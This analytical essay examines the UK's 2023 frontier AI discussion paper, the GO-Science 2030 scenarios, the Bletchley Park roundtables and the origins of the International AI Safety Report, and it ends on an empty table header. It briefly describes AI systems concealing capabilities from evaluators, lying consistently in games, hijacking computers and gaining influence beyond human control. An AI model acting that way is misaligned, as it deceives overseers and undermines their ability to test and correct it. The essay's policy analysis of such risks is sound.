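Some disagreements are also about values. The Delphi panel disagreed over how much responsibility should fall on the companies that supply computing power and data. Saeri and colleagues note that more data won't settle this, because the answer depends on how one weighs direct against distant causes and who should be legally liable. An official can average the panel's ratings on that question, but the average only summarises the opinions of people who weren't elected to decide it.

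## The UK government's discussion paper and scenarios of 2023

On 25 October 2023, a week before the first AI summit opened at Bletchley Park, the UK government published a discussion paper on what frontier AI could do and what might go wrong. The government wanted delegates to start from a shared account of the risks. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers and officials on scientific evidence, wrote two annexes. Annex A is a paper on future risks, with short versions of five scenarios for AI in 2030, and Annex C is the full scenario report. GO-Science named most of its contributors and explained its method step by step, so outsiders can check more of this exercise than of a typical closed roundtable.

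### Who wrote and reviewed the papers

Eight outside experts reviewed the discussion paper: Alexander Babuta, Yoshua Bengio, Paul Christiano, Sara Hooker, William Isaac, John McDermid, Arvind Narayanan and Irene Solaiman. Their views on AI varied. Christiano, for instance, is known for research on keeping advanced AI under human control, and Narayanan for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. The UK government wrote that the panel "only provided comments for consideration". The paper doesn't show which comments the government accepted or whether any of the reviewers objected to its content.

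GO-Science consulted more widely for the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, combining desk research with advice from over 50 experts between April and September 2023. It thanked them for working to "often unreasonable" deadlines. Some gave advice, attended workshops or commented on drafts, but the acknowledgements don't show who did what. Of the 50 people named there, 15 worked for AI or technology companies, including seven at Google DeepMind. Most of the others were academics. McDermid is named there and was also on the review panel, so the two groups weren't fully independent of each other.

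GO-Science warned that many of the experts who predict artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks, stand to profit from the prediction, while independent experts usually can't inspect the models. The people it consulted predicted that AGI would arrive between 2025 and 2070, though some said it never would. Several at the leading laboratories thought some form of it was possible within five to ten years. GO-Science published these estimates without averaging them, which was sensible because people define AGI so differently, but it didn't report how many experts held each view.

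Annex A and the discussion paper both carry a notice that they are not government policy, which lets officials publish material that ministers haven't formally agreed. However, in the introduction to the discussion paper, the UK government wrote that it "believes more research into AI risk is needed" and that the report would explain why. This is a mild policy position, and the paper ends with the same conclusion.

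### How GO-Science built the scenarios

The full method is in GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), which drew on more than 70 experts across the two annexes. GO-Science started with 27 things that were both important to the future of AI and hard to predict, and grouped them into five "critical uncertainties":

- how capable AI systems become
- who owns them and who can get access to them
- how safe they are
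- how much people and businesses use them
- how far countries cooperate

For each uncertainty, GO-Science described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. At the low end of capability, AI improves gradually and people still oversee its work. At the high end, an early form of AGI sets its own goals and improves itself. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 32 combinations, too many for officials to use.

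GO-Science narrowed down the 32 combinations by checking every outcome against every outcome on the other axes, a technique called morphological analysis. Each of the 40 pairs occurs in eight combinations, so rejecting one pair as incoherent rules out all eight. Workshop participants thought, for example, that unsafe systems fitted best with open access and high capability, because misuse is harder to control when anyone can obtain a powerful model. They associated safer systems with wide use and international cooperation. Thirteen combinations remained, and experts voted to help choose the final five.

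The vote was about which scenarios were diverse and interesting. Nobody was voting on which were likely, and GO-Science repeatedly told readers that the scenarios were not predictions. It scored the final set from 1 (low) to 5 (high):

| Uncertainty | Unpredictable Advanced AI | AI Disrupts the Workforce | AI "Wild West" | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | AI Disappoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
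| Capability | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Open access | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Global cooperation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

None of the five scenarios describes a good future. GO-Science left out any new action by the UK government so that officials could add their own policies and see what changed. Most of its experts thought a favourable outcome would need government action, so it also left out favourable outcomes. This is reasonable for testing policies, but it weakens one of the report's findings. GO-Science concluded from the scenarios that stronger international cooperation would help in every future. But cooperation never scores above 3 in any of them, so GO-Science could not check whether the problems shrank in a highly cooperative future. The conclusion may well be right, but it rests more on the experts' prior beliefs than on the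 scenarios.

GO-Science recommended three exercises to officials. In backcasting, they describe the future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. In stress-testing, they run a proposed policy through each scenario to find where it fails. They can also test a plan against sudden shocks, using GO-Science's "wildcards", such as a popular movement to protect AI systems from people.

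### A policy tested against one scenario

In the scenario "Unpredictable Advanced AI", a conflict in 2025 disrupts chip supplies from a major manufacturer, and only the big laboratories can afford the chips that are left. Open-source developers, who release their software for anyone to use and change, turn to systems that need less computing power. Several well-known researchers leave the big companies to join them because they dislike how much power those companies hold.

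In the late 2020s, open-source developers combine several narrow AI tools into agents that can plan and carry out long tasks. The agents pursue their goals with little regard for side effects, and some pirate software or hijack other people's computers. The big laboratories catch up within weeks, but by then attackers have the tools too. Cyberattacks on public services become more frequent and severe, and by 2030 intelligence services learn that terrorist groups are using the agents to develop biological weapons. Meanwhile, academics use the same agents to find new vaccines and materials for storing energy. Start-ups adopt the agents quickly, while the public sector is slow to do so.

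Officials could require a safety test before release for any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, but that rule would fail in this scenario. The dangerous agents are assembled from tools that each need little computing power, so no single model has to cross the threshold, and users can alter the agents after release. In "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", one large company builds the most powerful system with a vast amount of computing power, so the rule would apply to it. The test may still fail, because evaluators suspect that the system recognises when they are testing it and hides what it can do.

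The official might keep the rule, pay for better tests and look for ways to deal with open models after release. GO-Science drew similar lessons from the first scenario. It suggested that laws might have to cover anyone who develops or uses such systems, and that governments might need ways to track them or shut them down, but warned that restrictions could slow useful research. The exercise can reveal a gap in a policy without an estimate of how likely the scenario is. But deciding how much to spend on closing the gap requires that estimate, which the scenarios don't provide.

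### Misuse, social harms and loss of control

In the discussion paper, the UK government grouped the risks under societal harms, misuse and loss of control. It was most confident about misuse, writing that frontier AI would "almost certainly" continue to make attacks easier for less sophisticated criminals and other hostile actors. It was less certain about specific threats. Models could already help people plan cyberattacks, but only to a limited extent because their answers were often wrong. Experts disagreed about the danger from biological weapons, and studies had not yet controlled for what people could find with an ordinary web search.

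The societal harms included false information, lost jobs and biased decisions. The government thought many of these would be existing problems that AI made worse. It expected false content to become cheaper to produce and harder to spot, and cited a survey in which 30% of British adults who go online were unsure or didn't consider whether information was true. It reported that jobs in IT, finance and law were the most exposed, but left open whether new roles would make up for the losses.

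People could lose control of AI in two ways. They might gradually hand over important decisions because AI is cheaper or better at making them, until taking them back becomes too difficult. Or AI systems might act to gain influence, which would require both a tendency to do so and the ability to overcome human countermeasures. The government thought that the systems of 2023 lacked this ability, though it saw early signs of it. In simple games, for example, models could keep up a consistent lie. In one online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with the help of a model set up to favour one opinion, and many moved towards that opinion.

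The government wrote that "many experts" thought loss of control very unlikely and that "many experts" feared a permanent catastrophe, but it did not indicate how many held each view. It was more precise about timing, citing some surveys in which the median machine-learning researcher gave human-level AI more than a 10% chance by 2035. It also noted criticism of these surveys and added that many researchers, perhaps most, did not expect human-level AI within twenty years.

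Annex A goes further and discusses human extinction. The UK government found "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future frontier AI could pose an existential threat, while noting that many experts thought this highly unlikely. It is very hard to rule anything out for a technology that doesn't exist yet, so a minister can learn almost nothing about the probability from this finding. The discussion paper avoids this problem by concluding that the risks need more research "regardless of likelihood". That is defensible, since disagreement is itself a reason to do research, but it also means that the experts could have given very different answers without changing the recommendation.

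### The reactions and the dispute over "frontier AI"

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak gave a speech on AI the day after the discussion paper came out. The Science Media Centre, a British press office that sends scientists' comments to journalists, collected responses to both in *expert reaction to PM speech on AI*. Two of the respondents had opposite impressions of the paper. Stuart Armstrong, who co-founded a company working on AI alignment, thought it made the "bold claim" that AI might pursue its own goals and destroy humanity. Gopal Ramchurn of the University of Southampton thought the speech and the paper showed attention moving away from existential risk and towards misuse. The paper uses the word "many" so often on both sides of the debate that readers can easily find the view they were expecting.

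Several comments were favourable. Maria Liakata of Queen Mary University of London thought the reports summarised the research well, although she had contributed to Annex A. Nicole Wheeler of the University of Birmingham, whose work the government had cited, said the risks were "not over-hyped" and wanted safeguards in place before anyone was certain that superintelligence was near. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute had expected the government to concentrate on far-fetched risks and was relieved to find so much about present ones, but he called the lack of attention to AI's environmental impact "a huge oversight".

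Harish Tayyar Madabushi of the University of Bath disagreed more fundamentally with the discussion paper's account of the risks, even though it cited his research. That research had found that language models' apparently new abilities come largely from following examples in a prompt, from memory and from skill with language. He took this as evidence that the models posed no existential threat.

The sharpest criticism was about scope. Kieran Zucker of the University of Leeds objected that the term "frontier AI" left out the more specialised systems companies were already selling, which carried most of the same risks. Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge said most people's concerns were "not on the table". Mike Cook of King's College London thought private companies had clearly influenced the government's messaging.

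The discussion paper itself supports Zucker's point. The UK government argued that people already hand control to AI systems that cause harm, and cited recommendation algorithms that lead people to extremist content and medical algorithms that misdiagnose patients. Most such systems do a single job and fall outside the paper's definition of frontier AI. The paper therefore used harms from narrow AI to explain the dangers of frontier AI, even though the summit was not meant to be about narrow AI.

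Many civil society groups saw the summit's narrow scope as evidence that powerful companies had captured the idea of AI safety, according to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary from an American think tank. US Vice President Kamala Harris made a milder criticism in a speech during the summit, when she asked whether a faulty algorithm that caused an elderly man to lose his healthcare plan was not "existential for him".

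UK officials replied that the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI either dealt mainly with other aspects of AI or consisted largely of advanced economies, so a wider group of countries needed somewhere to discuss frontier models. CSIS counted nine countries at Bletchley that belonged to none of those bodies, including China, Kenya and Indonesia. This is a good reason to hold a summit on frontier AI but a weaker reason to leave other harms off the main agenda, because those nine countries were not members of the bodies that were supposed to deal with those harms.

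The government replied to its critics again after the summit, when its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reported participants' view that work on frontier risks did not exclude work on existing ones. A government with many departments can do both, but this is harder at a two-day meeting, where time spent on one subject leaves less for the other. In Annex A, GO-Science had partly anticipated the critics by warning that it would be inefficient to concentrate on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear near-term ones.

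The critics were right that the definition settled much of the agenda in advance. The government published the summit's objectives on 4 September, seven weeks before the discussion paper, and the first was a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI. GO-Science also described the definition as the government's own choice. The evidence that companies chose it is much weaker. The 15 company employees on GO-Science's list show that the industry had access to officials, and Google DeepMind had a lot of access, but this doesn't show that companies controlled the decision. A government wholly under their influence would also have been unlikely to publish a warning about their commercial motives.

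### What the summit and later documents took from the papers

The clearest acknowledgement of the discussion paper is in the chair's summary, where the UK government called it "an initial step" towards a shared understanding of the risks. The government was citing its own work, so this shows little about whether other delegations used the paper. The summary also says participants found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability especially pressing. The first two match headings in the discussion paper, but AI safety researchers already used both terms widely, and the summary might well have included them if nobody had read the paper. An earlier draft of the summit declaration, or another delegation's notes, would be better evidence if it showed a change after the paper arrived.

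Two government decisions are weak evidence that the paper influenced policy. The government had written that there was little public capacity to check AI models independently, and the next day Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute to do such checks. A new public body takes more than a day to plan, so the published paper can't have prompted the decision. Officials may have seen drafts earlier, but it is at least as likely that the same people were preparing the paper and the announcement together. The government also chose Bengio, one of the paper's eight reviewers, to chair an international report on the science of frontier AI. He had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and sat on a United Nations scientific board, so he would have been an obvious candidate even without seeing the paper.

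The scenarios were used for longer. The short versions were available at the summit, but the UK government added the full report to its website only on 28 April 2025, some 18 months later. In her foreword to GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, an update published in June 2026, the government's chief scientific adviser wrote that departments across government had used the originals to test policies. She names no policy that changed as a result, and her office has an interest in reporting that people use its work. The science department and the AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) helped to produce the update, which is stronger evidence that the scenarios were useful. They would have had little reason to spend staff time on it if they thought the first set useless.

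The update keeps the method and most of the original uncertainties, although labour displacement is now separate and "Safety" has become "Security". GO-Science said it changed the titles for clarity. But "Security" also matches the AI Security Institute's new name, which suggests that policy was shaping the scenarios as well as being shaped by them. The update also adds a more favourable scenario, "Augmented Growth", in which countries cooperate on safety standards, filling the main gap in the first set.

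By June 2026, part of the 2023 work was out of date. In the "AI Disappoints" scenario, the best systems of 2030 were only just moving beyond advanced text and image generation. GO-Science now considered AI systems highly autonomous and better than experts in some fields, and even its new slow-progress scenarios assumed substantial further gains. It also described the risk of extinction in stronger terms, listing "potentially even existential harms" among its key findings without repeating there that many experts had thought such harm highly unlikely.

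Nothing in these documents shows instrumental use of the experts' input. The discussion paper's role in the UK's own choices looks mostly symbolic, because the government had already fixed the summit's scope and used the paper to explain why the subject deserved attention. The paper may have had some conceptual influence on delegations new to the topic, but the chair's summary is not enough to establish that. The scenarios are a better example of conceptual use. They were meant to change how officials think about an uncertain future, and other parts of government found them useful enough to help write a second edition.

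## Roundtables before and at the Bletchley Park summit

While GO-Science was finishing its papers in the autumn of 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was meeting people who mostly had no place at the summit. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introduction to the event, set a limit of around 100 participants to keep the discussion "small and focused". It offered everyone else a programme of meetings beforehand and promised that the outcomes of four official ones would "feed directly into the summit planning".

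Each of the four had a partner organisation. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, hosted the first on 11 October, about British strengths in AI safety. The British Academy followed on 12 October with AI and the public good; the trade association techUK on 17 October with AI's opportunities and risks; and the Royal Society on 25 October with risks across the sciences. The whole programme had 24 events, according to the government's summary of pre-summit engagement, another page headed *AI Safety Summit* (2023). They included roundtables for business leaders, venture capital firms and think tanks, and ministers attended most of them. The public could question Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, on X, and the science secretary, Michelle Donelan, on LinkedIn. City AM's *Why the next part of the Government's AI safety plan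 should be citizen engagement* pointed out that these two sessions were the only parts of the programme open to everyone.

The government had settled much before the meetings finished. It had set the objectives by early September and published the *AI Safety Summit programme* (2023) on 16 October, the day before techUK's event. By 19 October, Fortune (2023) reported, attendees had a draft communique that named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns. Officials were still negotiating the final wording, so a later meeting could have changed a phrase. But the Royal Society's experts met only a week before the summit, too late to change the agenda much.

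### Two accounts of the British Academy's roundtable

The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, brought DSIT officials and academics together in private. It then published its own note, *Possibilities of AI for the public good* (2023), so outsiders can compare what the Academy thought important with what the government later reported. The note is not a neutral check on the government's account, because the Academy named no speakers, did not report how many people held each view, and has an interest in showing that its own disciplines are useful to AI policy.

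The Academy opened with its main message, that policymakers should pay attention to near-term and medium-term risks as well as long-term ones. It warned that concentrating on "speculative, long-term risks" could lead the public to think nobody was dealing with present ones. This was a criticism of the summit's emphasis, made to the department organising it. In the government's summary, participants "broadly agreed with the risks of frontier AI" on the summit's agenda and "also highlighted additional potential risks". Both accounts could be accurate, because the summary covers all 24 events and other participants may have been happier with the agenda than the Academy's were. But the summary doesn't mention that anyone thought the emphasis itself could do harm.

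The government also softened other points. The Academy's note says the UK is unlikely to be the top global leader in AI innovation, though it could lead on safety and responsibility. The government left out this doubt and reported a suggestion from businesses that the UK was already a global leader in safe deployment. The Academy also worried that only a few companies could afford to build large language models, and wanted regulation to take account of monopolies. The government mentioned monopoly power in one clause and wrote more about the opposite concern, that complicated rules would favour technology giants over start-ups.

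The two texts also differ on the public's role. The Academy wanted officials to find out which benefits people want from AI, such as better social housing, and recalled the backlash that followed poor public engagement on genetically modified organisms. The government recorded that hearing public views was important, but its suggestion that more communication about AI's benefits would help with "public scepticism and fears" is closer to persuading people than to consulting them.

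Some of the Academy's points appear in the government's summary, including financial crime, harmful online content, bias and the need for social scientists, but many other people were making the same points in 2023. Disinformation during armed conflict is a more specific subject, and its appearance in both texts is modest evidence that officials used their notes from the meeting.

### What the government's rules let a reader conclude

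The government said a point could enter the summary if it represented "significant views from a plurality of participants" or "valuable insight from at least one participant". Nobody had to provide evidence for a claim. The events "did not seek to validate if there was a single shared position", and officials warned that they couldn't include every view.

These rules suit a search for ideas. One person in a room of forty may have noticed a problem that the rest missed, and a majority rule would have excluded it. But officials didn't define "significant" or "valuable", and "plurality" can mean either several people or the largest group, so the authors could include or omit almost anything that participants said.

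Suppose, hypothetically, that 300 people attended the events. One proposed a licence for AI developers, and 60 asked for a ban on facial recognition in public places. Officials could have printed the licence proposal and omitted the ban without breaking any of their rules. A reader can infer from the printed proposal that somebody probably made it and that officials found it worth repeating, but not how many people agreed, whether they were right, or how popular the omitted proposals were.

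As in Wilton Park's report, phrases such as "broadly agreed" and "many participants" imply a count, but the events were not designed to produce one. The claim of broad agreement with the summit's agenda is one of the least supported in the text, though it was probably the most useful to the organisers.

The summary's account of the order of events is doubtful too. Officials described the conversations as building on the "recently published discussion paper", but that paper came out on 25 October, after three of the four official events. Some participants may have seen a draft, or someone writing at the end of October may have made two busy months look more orderly than they were.

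### The roundtables at Bletchley Park

The summit drew approximately 150 representatives. On 1 November they divided into eight roundtables, four about risks and four about what different groups should do. The summaries were a few bullet points each:

| Subject | Chair | A point from the published summary |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | François-Philippe Champagne, Canadian minister | The latest systems make attacks slightly easier for less sophisticated people |
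| Unpredictable advances | Yi Zeng, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Nobody can withdraw a dangerous open-access model after its release |
| Loss of control | Josephine Teo, Singaporean minister | Restrictions on some development, or even a pause, may be suitable |
| Integration into society | Marietje Schaake, Stanford Cyber Policy Institute | Governments should make better use of the legal tools they already have |
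| Developers | Michelle Donelan, UK minister | Companies must improve their safety policies within months, and these don't replace regulation |
| National policymakers | Rebecca Finlay, Partnership on AI | Regulation and innovation are not opposites |
| International community | Tino Cuéllar, Carnegie Endowment | Countries need a shared understanding of frontier AI within the next 12 months |
| Scientists | Angela McLean, UK chief scientific adviser | Developers should bear the burden of proving that their systems are safe |

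The organisers kept journalists out of these sessions, as Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit review* noted, so the published summaries are most of the public record. The UK government released them the same day, leaving participants little time to correct them, and nothing in the document suggests that it asked for corrections. Julian David, the head of techUK, told Computer Weekly that the need for practical implementation was "a big thing" at all the roundtables he attended, though the summaries suggest it came up less often.

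The summaries also vary widely in style. The scientists' summary reads like somebody's notes, with advice to discuss open and closed release of models "but not too heatedly". The loss-of-control summary is much more diplomatic and contains a serious disagreement without describing it.

It begins with points that few people in 2023 would have disputed. AI systems needed human prompting, generally failed at long plans and had little ability to act in the real world, though future models would probably improve. It then states that current models "do not present an existential risk" and that it is unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that substantially evades human control. These statements could satisfy a sceptic, but the next sentence repeats the phrase from GO-Science's Annex A, "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI, which people with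 very different estimates of the risk could all accept.

The passage ends by calling the question "an active discussion among AI researchers". This attributes the disagreement to researchers in general, when it would have been more useful to report which positions the roundtable participants took and why.

Two people are unlikely to have come up with Annex A's phrase independently, so either a participant repeated it or, more probably, UK officials reused it when writing up the session. This is better evidence that the government's paper influenced the summit's records than anything in the chair's summary of the whole event. It also means the sentence may not be the roundtable's own conclusion.

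The boldest idea in the summary is also the most cautiously worded. More substantive action "may be suitable", and this "may include" greater restrictions on some aspects of frontier AI development or "potentially even a pause". The next point adds that any such measure depends on governments being able to stop bad actors from getting round it. Evidently someone proposed a pause and someone else objected, but the summary does not identify them or record how many others agreed with them. A day later, the UK government listed eight "more ambitious policies" for future summits to discuss. These included making developers prove that a model is safe before deploying it and testing models early in training, but not a pause.

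UK ministers chaired three further roundtables on 2 November, about priorities to 2028, next steps for collaboration, and the opportunities of AI. The summary of the opportunities session is almost entirely a list of benefits, from detecting fraud to diagnosing cancer, and records no disagreement. According to the UK government, participants in the session on next steps called a new "State of the Science" report an important first step and wanted countries to nominate experts to its advisory panel. The government had already decided to commission the report.

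### Where the International AI Safety Report came from

The report is the clearest lasting product of the summit, and the engagement summary appears to show outsiders asking for it. Officials wrote in the summary that a key theme across the events was the need for a clearer, evidence-based picture of AI's risks. They saw "significant benefit in a synthesised assessment of the globally available evidence base" and said the UK "would be well placed to lead on this". Two days later the UK commissioned such an assessment. Read in that order, the documents suggest that the government acted on what it heard.

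The dates tell a different story:

| Date in 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 September | The government makes a shared understanding of frontier AI risks its first summit objective |
| 11, 12 and 17 October | The Turing Institute, British Academy and techUK hold their events |
| 19 October | Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt propose an international scientific panel on AI safety |
| 25 October | The Royal Society holds its event |
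| 26 October | Rishi Sunak proposes a global expert panel and a "State of AI Science" report |
| 27 October | The Carnegie Endowment publishes a longer version of the Suleyman and Schmidt proposal |
| 31 October | The government's engagement summary carries this date |
| 2 November | The UK commissions the report |

Five days before the date on the summary, Sunak (2023) said in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* that he would ask the summit to set up a panel inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments. He also said that the new AI Safety Institute would "carefully examine, evaluate, and test new types of AI" to understand what each model could do. The same words appear in the summary's section on next steps, so the officials who wrote it had almost certainly read the speech and knew that the prime minister had already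 proposed a synthesised assessment when they called for one.

Officials also didn't attribute the call to anybody. According to the summary, some participants directly mentioned the need for a clearer picture of the risks. Officials inferred the rest from "the sheer range of views and admissions of ambiguity" at the events, and then set out the remedy in their own voice. An official summarising the events after 26 October would have had good reason to write that sentence whether many participants had asked for an assessment or none had, so it is almost no evidence that the roundtables led to the report.

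The published summary can't have caused the decision, but the meetings could have. Three of the official events took place more than a week before Sunak's speech, and an official could have taken an idea from one of them back to Downing Street. The British Academy's note doesn't support this, since it asks for input from many disciplines and new social science research, but not for a synthesis of existing evidence. The Turing Institute's event is a more plausible source because it dealt with international collaboration. The conclusion would change if a dated note from that meeting showed that a participant proposed an assessment and an official passed the idea on.

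A more visible source is *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman, 2023), a Financial Times article of 19 October that addressed the coming summit directly. Suleyman, who then ran the AI company Inflection, and his co-author Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, proposed an International Panel on AI Safety that would bring together existing knowledge about AI's capabilities and risks. The panel would do no primary research, make no policy proposals and keep to a narrow scope.

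The UK commissioned a report with all three features. In *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the UK government specified that the report would have a "narrowly defined scope", summarise existing research "rather than producing new material", and make no policy or regulatory recommendations. The resemblance is closer than anything in the engagement summary. But Sunak and the two businessmen all named the IPCC as their model, and the IPCC also reviews published research without conducting its own, so the resemblance may come from a shared source. Even their shared argument that politicians should understand AI before regulating it fits the cautious approach in the government's March 2023 White Paper.

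Suleyman and Schmidt, however, wanted a standing body of scientists, free of political appointees, that would report regularly. Sunak wanted the countries and organisations at the summit to nominate the panel. The UK ended up with a compromise in which academics would write the report and government representatives would advise them. A week is also a short time for a newspaper article to become a prime minister's international proposal, although the proposers may have spoken to officials privately beforehand. The article may have prompted Sunak's plan or strengthened one that officials already had, but the public record doesn't show which.

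People behind the proposal had close ties to the summit. The Carnegie Endowment's longer version, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023), also listed Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, among its seven authors. Cuéllar, the endowment's president, went on to chair the summit's roundtable on the international community. He told reporters afterwards that he had seen "real enthusiasm" for a scientific panel. He was well placed to judge, but he was describing the reception of his own idea. None of the eight summaries from 1 November mentions a panel or a report, although his roundtable made a shared understanding of AI's capabilities and risks a priority.

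The government's account is consistent with a plan made before the summit. In Sunak (2023), *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, the prime minister told delegates that he had proposed the panel "last week" and that the whole international community had now agreed. In its chair's summary, the UK government called the report "the UK's initiative" and credited the four partner events with allowing "substantive, practical discussion", but named nothing that they changed. Officials had advertised the events as feeding into the summit and would have benefited from pointing to a result. Most likely, the roundtables gave officials more reason to think the plan worthwhile, and officials then wrote the summary as though the plan had grown out of the roundtables.

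The single report described in November 2023 became a regular assessment. Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and the UK provided the secretariat. Its advisory panel had members from 30 countries, the United Nations and the European Union, according to DevelopmentAid's *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*, and its guiding principles again drew on the IPCC's practice. The government had promised to publish the report before the next summit, but only an interim version, by then renamed the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, was ready when that summit met in Seoul in May 2024. The first full edition appeared under the present name in January 2025, according to the UK government's notice on the *International AI Safety Report*, and the second followed in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. A regular assessment is closer to what Suleyman and Schmidt had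 asked for than a single report, although it began as a government commission and they had wanted an independent body.

### The dispute over invitations

Two days before the summit, more than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and experts sent Sunak an open letter calling the event "a missed opportunity". Connected by Data, the Trades Union Congress (TUC) and Open Rights Group coordinated the letter. Signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and the main American and European trade union confederations. Cantwell-Corn (2023) published extracts for Connected by Data in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*.

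The signatories objected to the guest list and the agenda, and they thought one explained the other. In their view, attendees at a "closed door event" were speculating about remote risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules", while other people were already losing jobs to decisions made by algorithms or being refused fair treatment on loans because of their postcode. The signatories argued that these people should have had an equal seat at the table. Kate Bell of the TUC complained that unions had been "denied proper representation".

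The organisers had given their reasons for limiting attendance before the letter appeared. Clifford wrote in early October that about 100 places would be split roughly between ministers, heads of frontier AI companies, academics and international civil society, which meant "very tough choices about invitations", as the technology news site DIGIT reported. He said the venue was small and the organisers wanted a tightly focused meeting, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). The government also pointed to its engagement programme, which it called "truly inclusive".

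Lack of space doesn't explain who received the places, although a small meeting does need a short list and ministers are more likely to speak frankly in front of 100 people than 1,000. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 40 "industry and related organisations" on the final list, 34 of them technology companies. About 150 people eventually attended, which also suggests that the limit of 100 was flexible, unless the two figures counted different people. The engagement programme was a weak substitute for attending, since most of its meetings were also by invitation and the agenda was public before the last of them took place.

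The government invited some of its critics. The UK government's list of confirmed attendees (2023) includes the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and the AI Now Institute, and AI Now had signed the open letter. The signatories had described civil society's involvement as "selective and limited", which is a fairer complaint than total exclusion. On the summit's first day, a group of civil society attendees issued a statement, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023), urging governments to put regulation of well-established harms ahead of a narrow focus on frontier models. Critics inside and outside the summit were making much the same demand, so inviting more of them might not have changed the agenda unless the organisers had also been willing to reopen it. Some delegates wanted wider participation next time, including the Dutch digital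 minister, Alexandra van Huffelen, who told Computer Weekly that she would like unions and other communities to be more involved.

The UK's four national academies took a milder line after the summit. The British Academy's *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*, which the Royal Society, the Royal Academy of Engineering and the Academy of Medical Sciences also signed, welcomed the progress and accepted that longer-term risks were important. But it insisted that near-term risks "must be addressed", that AI was not solely a technical matter, and that the public should be involved "from the outset". The British Academy had already published all three points in its note of the October roundtable. Two of the four academies had been official partners in the engagement programme, with better access to the organisers than almost any of the letter's signatories, but they still thought it necessary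 to repeat the advice in public afterwards.

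## Think-tank workshops on what the summits should achieve

While most critics of the Bletchley summit wanted it to cover more than frontier AI, two research groups accepted that focus and asked what a summit on it should produce. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation, held a workshop in 2023, before the UK government had published detailed aims for the summit. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford held another before the Paris summit of February 2025, on how the series should continue. Both workshops led to papers for summit organisers, and some of what they proposed has since happened.

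### GovAI's six outcomes

GovAI's workshop was small, ran under the Chatham House Rule and had no government involvement. Garfinkel and Heim, in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, sorted most of the attendees' suggestions into six kinds of outcome:

- a joint statement by governments, which should at least acknowledge extreme safety risks as a global priority
- the beginnings of new international institutions, for example to build expert consensus or to evaluate and audit models
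- publicity for the UK's own policies, such as a system for evaluating models and plans to license them
- commitments from AI companies, such as spending a minimum share of their resources on safety or pausing development after certain test results
- wider awareness of the risks, through demonstrations, discussions and press coverage
- an agreement to hold a summit every year, possibly with expert working groups as well

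The post was not a consensus statement. Garfinkel and Heim did not rank the six outcomes or report how many attendees supported each, so officials could not tell from it which outcomes the experts thought most valuable.

According to the post, several attendees thought the summit might be the only chance to bring China into productive talks on AI, because the G7 and the OECD would leave it out by default and the UN would struggle to make progress. China might accept rules more readily if it had helped to write them, and its AI policy might soon become harder to influence. One attendee opposed inviting China because its presence might put off other governments and make some subjects harder to discuss. Garfinkel and Heim thought smaller side meetings could partly solve this. The workshop followed the Chatham House Rule, but the China specialist Fynn Heide volunteered to be named as the source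 of the view that the summit could influence China, so readers could judge at least one speaker's expertise.

### What Bletchley produced

The Bletchley summit produced something in each of the six categories. On 1 November 2023 the UK, 27 other countries including China, and the European Union issued the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The next day a smaller group of leaders, without China, agreed a separate statement on safety testing. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), the paper that came out of the Oxford workshop, credits the early summits with helping to create AI safety institutes in the UK and the United States. Further summits followed in Seoul and Paris.

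Other groups had made similar proposals. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published *The UK AI Safety Summit* on 4 October 2023. The paper called on countries to work towards a common classification of AI risks and to cooperate on enforcement. Apollo had also asked the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team of technical experts, to hold two roundtables before the summit, one on assessing risks before a model is trained and the other on releasing models in stages. The Taskforce would then summarise the results in a brief of no more than four pages. At the summit, Apollo wanted evaluators to show delegates demonstrations of significant risks, which would have informed ministers and also advertised the kind of testing Apollo does.

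Caetano and Simpson-Young (2023) wrote *Gradient Institute policy recommendations for the AI Safety Summit* for an Australian research institute on 27 October. They wanted major nations, including China and the US, to recognise that an international agreement was urgent. A working group would then design an international body to set minimum safety standards for frontier AI and certify that each country's rules met them. Caetano and Simpson-Young wanted the working group to include independent experts and advocates of open-source AI, because they thought AI companies had already influenced the summit and might use it to protect their market position.

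| GovAI's suggested outcome | What Bletchley produced | Similar proposals |
|---|---|---|
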